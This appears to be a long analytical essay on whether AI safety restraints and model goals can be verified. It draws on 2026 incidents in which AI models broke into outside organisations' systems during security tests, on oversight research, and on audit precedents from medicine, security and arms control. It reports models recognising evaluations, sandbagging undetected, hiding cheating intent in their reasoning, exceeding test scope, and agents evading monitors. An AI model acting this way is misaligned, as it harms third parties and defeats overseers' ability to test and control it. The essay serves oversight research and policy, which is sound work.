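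The problem seems to be getting worse. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports from OpenAI's own summary that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. He thinks it safe to assume that, without a change of course, future versions will always know when they are being tested. That goes further than the evidence, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, and although the new model scored similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, those scores are less reassuring if it recognises more of the tests.

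Most of these estimates depend on what models write in their reasoning, so they may miss a model that recognises a test without writing that it has. GPT-6 Astra writes shorter and less informative reasoning than its predecessor, and can do more without writing any. OpenAI found that the model could deliberately underperform undetected when asked to. In a passage quoted by Transformer, the company admits that if the model tried to do so covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it."

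Training can also make written reasoning misleading. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, penalised a model during training when its reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model largely stopped stating this intention, which would have looked like a great improvement to anyone reading only the reasoning, but it kept cheating and hid its intent. Baker and colleagues therefore recommended against putting strong pressure on a model's reasoning, though Hollinsworth and colleagues note that developers have repeatedly done so by accident. Similarly, penalising a model for mentioning that it is being tested might lower the measured rate at which it recognises tests without lowering the real rate.

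### If goals become partly checkable

The experiments contradict the strongest version of claim B, that restraints can be checked but goals can't. Outsiders with enough access can already refute some claims about a model's goals, but they can't yet confirm that a model has no dangerous objective.

A regulator could use this difference by forbidding the release of any model that deceives users in more than a stated share of an agreed set of tests. Outsiders could repeat the tests, so a breach would be fairly easy to prove. The rule would stop some bad models without requiring anyone to certify that the others had good goals. Nobody could enforce a rule against hidden objectives in the same way, because no one could tell whether a developer had obeyed it.

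The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra fits a more limited version of claim B, because the model's own developers rejected it, and they had all the access they wanted. If regulators favour restraints because restraints can be checked, they should start asking for probe results and audits of hidden objectives as these become cheaper and outsiders get the access to run them. If regulators had that access and still showed no interest, concern about theft or costs to the industry would explain their choices better than checkability does.

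Regulators who adopted such tests could run into the problem Baker and colleagues found with written reasoning. A developer whose model has to pass a probe has a reason to train the model until it passes, and this might produce a more honest model or one whose lies the probe no longer detects. Auditors could make the second outcome less likely by keeping their probes and planted models secret, but they would still depend on the developer to give them activations from the same model it releases.

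## How the adopted restrictions have performed on current AI systems

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their AI models had broken into other organisations' computers during security tests. These incidents are direct evidence of whether restraints stop today's AI systems, but weaker evidence of whether they would stop a superhuman one, partly because some of the failures were ordinary carelessness.

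### Models that reached outside systems

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had detected an automated attack on its systems. According to *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), OpenAI revealed days later that its own models had carried out the attack.

This prompted Anthropic to go through its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, found among 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. In one case, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Xinhua's *Why U.S.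 AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026) reports that Meta confirmed in early August that one of its models had also hacked another company during testing.

Anthropic's first search had missed a fourth case, from January 2026, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found this breach in August while collecting records for an upcoming investigation by the evaluation group METR. It then filtered about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no other case as serious, leaving the total at four cases in seven runs.

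The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were different kinds of failure. Anthropic and its testing partner believed that the models had no internet access, but someone had set up the environment incorrectly, so the restraint was never in place. A simple check before each test could have revealed this. OpenAI's models got out of a properly isolated environment through a weakness nobody had known about, so an auditor could have truthfully certified the isolation the day before it failed.

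The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards to measure the most they could do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, one of the most capable models of the time, went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. According to Xinhua, AISI tested seven models and counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These results suggest that testers depend heavily on isolating models and cannot yet rely on the models' good behaviour instead.

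### A breach is easier to establish than a motive

Anthropic started its review on 23 July and had identified the first three cases by the next day. It took much longer to explain the models' behaviour, and its explanation changed.

In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, so they apparently mistook real targets for part of the exercise. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company wrote something similar to Congress and later walked it back.

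By September Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. It also searched its training data and found no single root cause.

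This comparison supports claim B better than most of the testimony does, because the same people investigated both questions about the same events with all the access they wanted. They could establish the breach in a day, but were still revising their account of the model's dispositions weeks later.

A breach also gives an authority something to act on, because it has a date and a victim, and the authority can compare it with what the developer said about its precautions. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, 2026, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*). On 4 December, Reuters carried a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such testing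 because of an exemption for research, so a breach can be easy to establish and still not be an offence.

The authority also has to find out about the breach. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's models, but outsiders learned of the January case only because Anthropic looked for it and published what it found. If fines discourage companies from looking for breaches, the number recorded could fall without any drop in the number that occur.

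### What the companies changed

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. By the end of the month it had published plans for better security and an independent METR review of its incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. AISI stopped giving models internet access by default in its hacking tests.

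Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and some of its riskier training. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier (a program that sorts activity into allowed and suspicious) that blocks apparent escape attempts before they take effect, ends the test and alerts a person. It resumed outside testing after asking its partners to follow new rules:

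- keep the model off the internet by default, and verify this before every test;
- confirm that the exercise has a solution, since models look for other routes when it does not;
- write the limits as instructions, not as statements about the environment;
- monitor each run as it happens, and stop it if the model goes out of bounds.

Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and with no internet connection. This tests both whether the isolation exists and whether it works. A company that cared only about appearances would have little reason to ask for such a test, so the request supports the economists' explanation over the ceremonial one. The test assumes that the model tries its best, but a model that wanted to escape later could fail on purpose. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform undetected when asked to.

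Anthropic also simulated parts of the incidents and tested newer models on them. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to the real internet, but they give Anthropic little reason to relax its restraints.

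### Restraints that nothing has tested

The isolation around Anthropic's tests appeared to work for months before the incidents came to light. A restriction can have no known failures because it is strong, because nobody noticed when it failed, or because nothing has seriously tried to get past it.

Suppose a barrier stops only half of a model's attempts to get past it. If the model makes one attempt in every 100,000 runs, the barrier still has about a 95% chance of a clean record over 10,000 runs, so a clean record hardly distinguishes it from a perfect barrier. If the model had made nine attempts, the weak barrier would have had only a 1 in 512 chance of stopping them all, so a clean record would be good evidence of a stronger barrier.

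How often a model tries to get past a restraint depends partly on its dispositions. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating, and in simulations it tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. A restraint could therefore have a good record with well-behaved models and still fail with a model that was no more intelligent but had been trained carelessly.

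METR raised a similar concern about Anthropic's overall safety. The company's August 2026 risk report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Writing for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

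If METR is right, Anthropic's models have not been capable enough to seriously test its restraints, so the absence of a catastrophe is little evidence that those restraints would prevent one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later with much more access to the company's data, agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

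Anthropic's own argument does not depend mainly on restraints either. The *Risk Report* (2026) claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". It rates catastrophic harm from such misalignment as only "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Anthropic is therefore more confident in a claim about its models' goals, which outsiders can barely check, than in its restraints against the worst case.

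Jurkovic and colleagues describe the October review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), written in March about Claude Opus 4.6, METR based its confidence partly on weeks of deployment without major incidents. An early version of that model had broken into real systems in January, and nobody would know for another five months. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not refute METR's reasoning. But it does show that a company can keep detailed records of what its models do and still not know about an incident.

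Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing how to verify safety claims before there is much worth verifying. She points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. This is also a problem for restraints, because how strong a restraint must be depends on how hard the AI will try to overcome it.

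### Filters against misuse

Restraints on human misuse have a better measured record, at least in a few narrow fields. Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs for help with dangerous weapons (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The filters cut the success rate of 10,000 automatically generated jailbreak prompts from 86% to 4.4%, while refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

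Filters have also become harder for experts to beat. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compared two models released six months apart. AISI's testers needed about ten minutes to find a jailbreak that worked on a wide range of biological misuse requests to the first model, and more than seven hours for the second. They still found such jailbreaks in every system they tested. A filter that takes experts seven hours to beat would stop many amateurs, but probably not a well-funded group.

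Filters designed to stop human misuse can also restrain the AI itself. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents to see which safeguards would have stopped them. The filters against hacking on its public model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked all three. The classifiers that block dangerous actions in its coding product would have blocked two, and its new live monitors reliably detected the behaviour. Andrew Soltan, a researcher at Oxford, told Xinhua that the breakouts show why safeguards are vital, because testers had intentionally turned them off. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew what the attacks looked like, and a new attack would probably be harder to catch.

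A filter works only when it is switched on. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk for that period. An ordinary audit of the filter's operation might have revealed the gap, but a laboratory test would not have.

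### Weaker overseers and stronger systems

Replaying the incidents also gave slight evidence about more capable AI. Anthropic had built monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact and look for sabotage or extreme recklessness. They missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated and no real harm was occurring. Nothing indicates that Mythos 5 was trying to fool a monitor. A system that did try, and could argue better than the monitor could judge, would presumably mislead it more often.

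Researchers have tried to measure this effect by having weaker models oversee stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treated oversight as a game between two players and rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If the stronger system leads by d points in a game, the overseer's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

An overseer with a rating equal to its opponent's wins half the time. One rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1%. But a lead in general ability does not always produce an equal lead in a particular game, because both players may be so bad or so good at it that extra ability makes no difference. Engels and colleagues therefore estimated how performance in each of four games depends on general ability.

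They then studied a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. They calculated how often this oversight would succeed when the final system was 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
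| Finding a backdoor hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap widens. Even at the best rate, oversight fails almost half the time, which would be alarming for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

Debate may do better because two strong systems work against each other and the weaker judge can use what each reveals. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) had judges answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read. Debate raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and of human judges from 60% to 88%. Judges also answered more accurately when the debaters were trained to be more persuasive. A growing gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is therefore not always bad for oversight, although debate would fail if the two debaters cooperated against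 the judge.

Later work used more realistic tasks. In *SHADE-Arena* (2025), Kutasov and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary job and a secret harmful one, with another model watching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most successful agent, completed both jobs undetected 27% of the time while an earlier Claude model monitored it. The agents' success depended heavily on being able to reason where the monitor could not see. The models in all these experiments are well behind those of late 2026, so the rates are out of date.

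These games differ greatly from containing a superhuman system. The overseer plays a known game against an expected kind of trick, whereas a superhuman system could use a method that nobody had considered part of the game. Researchers can also repeat a game thousands of times and learn from every defeat. The ratings come from models that people can already test, and nobody knows whether the fitted curves hold for far more capable ones.

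The games could also make oversight look less effective than it would be in practice. A real operator can combine monitoring with isolation, refuse to run the system, and get several chances to catch an escape. If an escape took ten steps and a monitor had an independent 10% chance of noticing each one, it would catch the escape about 65% of the time. But a capable system would look for steps the monitor could not recognise, and if the monitor missed all ten for the same reason, the extra chances would not help.

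## What studies found when other fields adopted checkable measures

Nobody can yet measure whether a restraint would hold a superhuman system, but researchers have studied the effects of many checkable measures that hospitals, factories and computer security departments adopted. These studies show how far adoption (an organisation has the rule), compliance (people follow it) and efficacy (it reduces harm) go together, and where one fails to lead to the next. Their results can't be combined into a single correlation, because researchers tend to pick measures that are controversial or very widespread.

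### Phishing training and forced password changes

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Many organisations train their staff to spot them. The US health department recommends that every medium or large healthcare organisation hold security training each year and send staff fake phishing emails each month. An auditor can easily check that staff were trained, since software records who has finished the course.

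Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed an eight-month trial with 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly divided the staff into five groups and sent each employee one fake phishing email a month. In four of the groups, people who clicked on the link saw one of four kinds of training page. People in the control group who clicked saw only an error message.

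The trained groups clicked less often, but the average difference was just 1.7 percentage points. The choice of email mattered far more, as these five examples show:

| Subject of the fake email | Control group who clicked | Trained groups who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 9.8–10.2% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
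| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

An attacker may need only one click. Even the least successful email got 1.8% of its recipients to click, so sending it to 1,000 people would produce about 18 clicks. By the end of the trial, 56% of the staff had clicked at least one link.

People closed more than half of the training pages within ten seconds and completed only 24% of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than those who received one and didn't finish it, but people who finish such exercises may be more careful anyway.

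The staff also had to take a separate security course every year, and in an average month about 84% of them were up to date. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken the course and how likely they were to click a phishing link. This is weaker evidence, because the organisation did not randomise the course, and a comparison by date would miss any small benefit that lasted for years. Still, an auditor checking completion records would have learned very little about how easily a phisher could get in.

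Ho and colleagues say such training spread partly because industry and regulators pushed to turn "verifiable compliance actions" into best practice, which supports claim B. They also point to a long series of studies that had found training effective. Many of those studies tested volunteers in laboratories, who in one case spent 15 minutes on the material. Institutions therefore had evidence that training worked, but it came from people who paid much more attention than busy hospital staff. The San Diego trial is also limited because it covered one organisation and counted clicks on fake emails, not real break-ins.

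Forced password changes, which were meant to lock out anyone who had stolen the old password, had less evidence behind them. The practice had been standard for over 25 years when Zhang, Monrose and Reiter published *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), the first analysis they knew of that measured whether it worked.

The University of North Carolina made its users choose a new password every three months. Researchers obtained scrambled passwords from 10,374 closed accounts and unscrambled many of them. They then wrote a program that guessed a user's later password by making small changes to an earlier one, such as turning "dance#7" into "dance#78".

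With unlimited guesses, the program found the later password in 41% of accounts, taking less than three seconds on average for each one it found. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but the program could still get into 17% of accounts with fewer than five guesses on average.

The researchers could test only the 7,752 accounts for which they had already worked out a suitable earlier password, so their sample may overrepresent people who choose weak passwords. However, strong passwords did not reliably protect users. The program succeeded on 40% of accounts in the fifth with the strongest passwords, compared with 22% in the second-weakest fifth.

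The program failed in most accounts, so these figures don't show that the rule was useless. The researchers also had no comparable accounts without forced changes, so they could not measure whether the rule led people to choose simpler passwords, as others had reported. But the rule made every user change their password on schedule, as an auditor would want, and a thief with an old password could often still work out the new one. Zhang and colleagues suggested that organisations might drop forced changes and ask for much stronger passwords instead.

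The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) eventually took a similar view. The 2017 edition of its *Digital Identity Guidelines* advised against requiring periodic password changes. The 2025 edition bans the practice for organisations that follow it, although they must require a new password if there is evidence that someone has compromised the old one. This supports the economists' explanation over the ceremonial one, because a standards body gave up a rule that was very easy to check. But the ban came 15 years after the North Carolina study.

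### A compulsory checklist for surgeons

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items for the operating team to go through. A 2009 study of its introduction found that the death rate in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8% and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%, as Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) report in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*. The UK's National Health Service started a nationwide programme within weeks of the 2009 study, and almost 6,000 hospitals around the world were soon using the checklist or had expressed interest in it. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry made hospitals publicly report how often they used a surgical checklist.

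Urbach and colleagues compared a three-month period before each hospital introduced a checklist with a three-month period afterwards. They covered 101 hospitals and more than 100,000 operations in each period. After adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant.

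The checklist may still have had an effect. If the fall in the death rate was real, it amounted to about 64 fewer deaths in three months. The adjusted odds of death after the checklist was introduced were 0.91 times the odds before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03, so the results fit anything from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. They are hard to reconcile with the near-halving of deaths reported in 2009. The comparison also had no control group, so other changes in the hospitals could have hidden a benefit or made it look as if there was one.

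Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health thought the explanation was probably simpler: the checklist "was not actually used". The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely* summarises his reply. Almost all of Ontario's large community hospitals reported 99% or 100% compliance in the first half of 2013, but Leape believed that hospitals everywhere game such figures. He cited a British study in which staff complied with the checklist 55% of the time before surgery and only 9% of the time after it, and a Dutch study that found full compliance in 39% of operations. He also thought three months was too short for an effect to appear.

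Other Canadian critics objected to the study's methods and conclusions in a commentary published by Longwoods, and worried that the study would do patients a disservice. One of them had travelled across the country many times to help hospitals introduce the checklist, which gave the critics relevant experience but also a stake in the answer.

Some independent evidence supports Leape's explanation. According to Urbach and colleagues, the only later studies to find benefits as large as those found in 2009 had combined checklists with team training or a broader safety system. But 97 Ontario hospitals had introduced their checklists with an educational programme or some other special effort. Hospitals that adopted early, perhaps out of enthusiasm, also did no better than those that adopted late.

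The reported compliance was misleading either way. Either staff skipped the checklist and the figures were false, or they used it and near-perfect compliance brought at most a modest improvement. The ministry could not tell which had happened from the percentages it collected from hospitals, because someone would have had to watch operations to find out.

Leape also thought Ontario had acted too early, because "regulation works best when a practice of unquestioned value has become the norm." AI regulators have often met only the second half of this condition, by requiring practices that were already the norm. Holden Karnofsky observed that governments find it easier to require what developers already do. But a practice can become normal among developers without anyone having established its value.

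### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

Many established medical practices have later turned out not to work, or to work no better than what they had replaced. Prasad and colleagues (2013) counted 146 such practices in *A Decade of Reversal*, and Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) counted 396 in a review of randomised trials in three medical journals.

Such counts do not measure what share of all medical practices fail, because researchers are more likely to test a practice they doubt, and leading journals may be more likely to publish a surprising result. Suppose that doctors use 1,000 practices and 100 of them do not work. If researchers' doubts lead them to test 50 of the bad practices and 50 of the good ones, half of their trials will overturn a practice, even though only a tenth of all practices are bad. The count would also be too low, because it would leave out the 50 bad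 practices that no one tested and that doctors would go on using.

The reversals show that trained professionals have widely adopted ineffective practices hundreds of times. This is relevant to claim C, that adoption is weak evidence of efficacy. It provides little evidence on claim B, because doctors adopted these practices for many reasons, and ease of auditing was probably seldom the main one.

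### Inspections and audits that reduced harm

Some checks reduce harm. California's workplace safety regulator randomly selected some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared these workplaces with similar ones that the regulator could have selected but did not. Injuries fell at the inspected workplaces, and the researchers detected no job losses.

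Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident. An unusually bad year is usually followed by a more ordinary one, so injuries would tend to fall after such visits even if the inspectors did nothing. The California study largely avoids this problem, which makes it much better evidence than a regulator's own record of improvement at workplaces it has inspected.

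Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. In the trial reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), the researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

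The legal limits were the same for both groups of plants, so the trial suggests that dishonest audits had been weakening a rule that could work. The trial changed several things at once, including the source of payment and the use of repeated measurements, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from each. A government that copied only the central fund might get less benefit. The AI companies that signed the White House accord will hire their own auditors, so the result is a reason to take seriously the dispute over who may audit them.

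These checks were closer to the harm than records of training or checklists are. An inspector in California could see a dangerous machine and order the employer to fix it, and an auditor in Gujarat measured the pollution that the law was meant to limit. A phishing course prevents a break-in only if the employee reads the material, remembers it, recognises a new trick and acts on it while busy. Checks may work better when they are closer to the harm, which would explain why these two succeeded, but a handful of cases cannot prove it.

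### A safety case that became paperwork, and a treaty that counted launchers

Reports on single cases are weaker evidence than trials, and people usually write them because something has gone wrong. But they can describe in more detail how a check stops reflecting the actual danger.

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and everyone on board died. Engineers had completed a safety case for the Nimrod fleet only a year or so earlier. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave concluded that the people responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. The safety case left many hazards unresolved and missed the serious danger of fuel reaching a very hot pipe.

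People can write even a safety case as a formality, as they did for the Nimrod aircraft. This matters now that Anthropic prefers strong arguments to lists of controls. A reviewer could ask whether such an argument ever led the developer to change anything. If it did not, either the system was already safe or nobody was really looking for problems.

In the SALT arms control agreements of the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile launchers because they could check the number by satellite. Neither country allowed the other's inspectors onto its missile bases, but each could photograph the other's missile silos and missile-carrying submarines from space. Satellite photographs could not show how many warheads a missile carried, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to many of their missiles. If a treaty allows 1,000 launchers, replacing the single warhead on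 each missile with three raises the number of warheads from 1,000 to 3,000 without violating the treaty.

The limit on launchers was still useful, because it capped one part of the competition and each side could see that the other was obeying. The negotiators also improved the proxy. Under the second agreement, which the US Senate never ratified, any missile of a type that a country had flight-tested with multiple warheads counted as having them, and the other side could observe those tests. The recent proposal to limit AI developers by perplexity has a similar weakness, since Jared Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The SALT experience suggests looking for something observable about that later stage of training too, before giving up on the limit.

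### What made security rules effective

The closest precedents for AI security rules are probably the American rules that protect nuclear plants, chemical sites, the electricity grid, health records, payment cards and government secrets. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at RAND reviewed these in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They concluded that four things are critical: an overseer with enough authority, staff and expertise; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and a means of enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and security had more gaps.

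The electricity industry's standards body ran a voluntary system for years, but some companies did not fully follow it, and in 2005 Congress gave the body the power to penalise them. The health department has had legal power but too few investigators. Between 2010 and 2023, its team investigating breaches of health records shrank by 30%, at one point to 60 investigators, while the number of incidents and complaints rose substantially.

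The evidence on verification is the most relevant to AI, because developers now write and assess much of their own safety policy. The health department at first relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread non-compliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records. The Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors found that some did not even use multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. The department now requires outside assessments for many contractors.

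Outside checks can also fail. Researchers tested the scanners that assess whether businesses protect payment card data and found that some did not consistently detect known weaknesses. As a result, some businesses with serious security holes received certificates.

Mitch and colleagues also describe a trade-off between rules that are easy to check and rules that suit the place they protect. A regulator can easily verify that a chemical site has a fence, but a fence makes little sense around a university building that stores dangerous chemicals on an open campus. Controlling who can enter the building would be better. The rules for chemical sites therefore set goals, such as deterring theft, and let each site propose how to meet them. This requires officials who can judge the proposals, and small organisations may struggle to write proposals at all. Fixed rules are clearer, but one security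 expert warned that organisations may meet every requirement and assume they are secure as a result.

Besides catching offenders, inspectors often advised organisations on how to meet the rules. The authorities mostly used penalties to get problems fixed, and kept the harshest for serious, repeated or wilful violations. These inspections may themselves have improved security, a benefit that a simple comparison of pass rates would not show.

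But in this review, "effective" mostly means that an approach got organisations to comply. Organisations publish so little about their security performance that Mitch and colleagues could not draw firm conclusions about which approaches produce the best security. Some of these rules are decades old and protect against ordinary human thieves and saboteurs, so the lack of an answer is reason to doubt that AI security rules will, by themselves, produce clear evidence that they work.

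### What carries over to AI

Several restraints on AI depend on employees refusing improper requests, such as a rule that two people must approve any copying of a model's weights. If standard training barely protects staff against ordinary fake emails, as in the phishing trial, a developer should not expect a similar course to protect them against an AI that is unusually good at persuasion. The trial is not evidence against limits built into the hardware, because those would not depend on staff in the same way.

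Companies could also copy the trial's design. A developer could plant acts of sabotage in a sealed test environment, switch a monitor on for a randomly chosen half of the runs, and count how many acts succeed with and without it. It could test human reviewers by hiding flaws in AI-written code and comparing how many are found by reviewers with and without special training. Such results would be much better evidence about today's threats than a record that the monitor was running or that the reviewers had finished a course. A regulator could ask for these results without prescribing a particular monitor.

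Developers would have to run these experiments quickly. The San Diego trial lasted eight months, and OpenAI now releases new models more often than that, so a result for one model may be out of date before anyone publishes it. AI security, like password theft but unlike most workplace injuries, also involves an adversary who can change tactics.

The main difference is that people in these other fields could eventually measure efficacy. Injuries, deaths and clicks were common enough to count, and after a failure in one place, people elsewhere could still learn from it. Even so, the Ontario study covered more than 200,000 operations and nearly 1,500 deaths without settling whether the checklist had a small benefit. No such record exists for superhuman systems, so people could keep trusting a restraint that doesn't work on such systems until the first time they need it.
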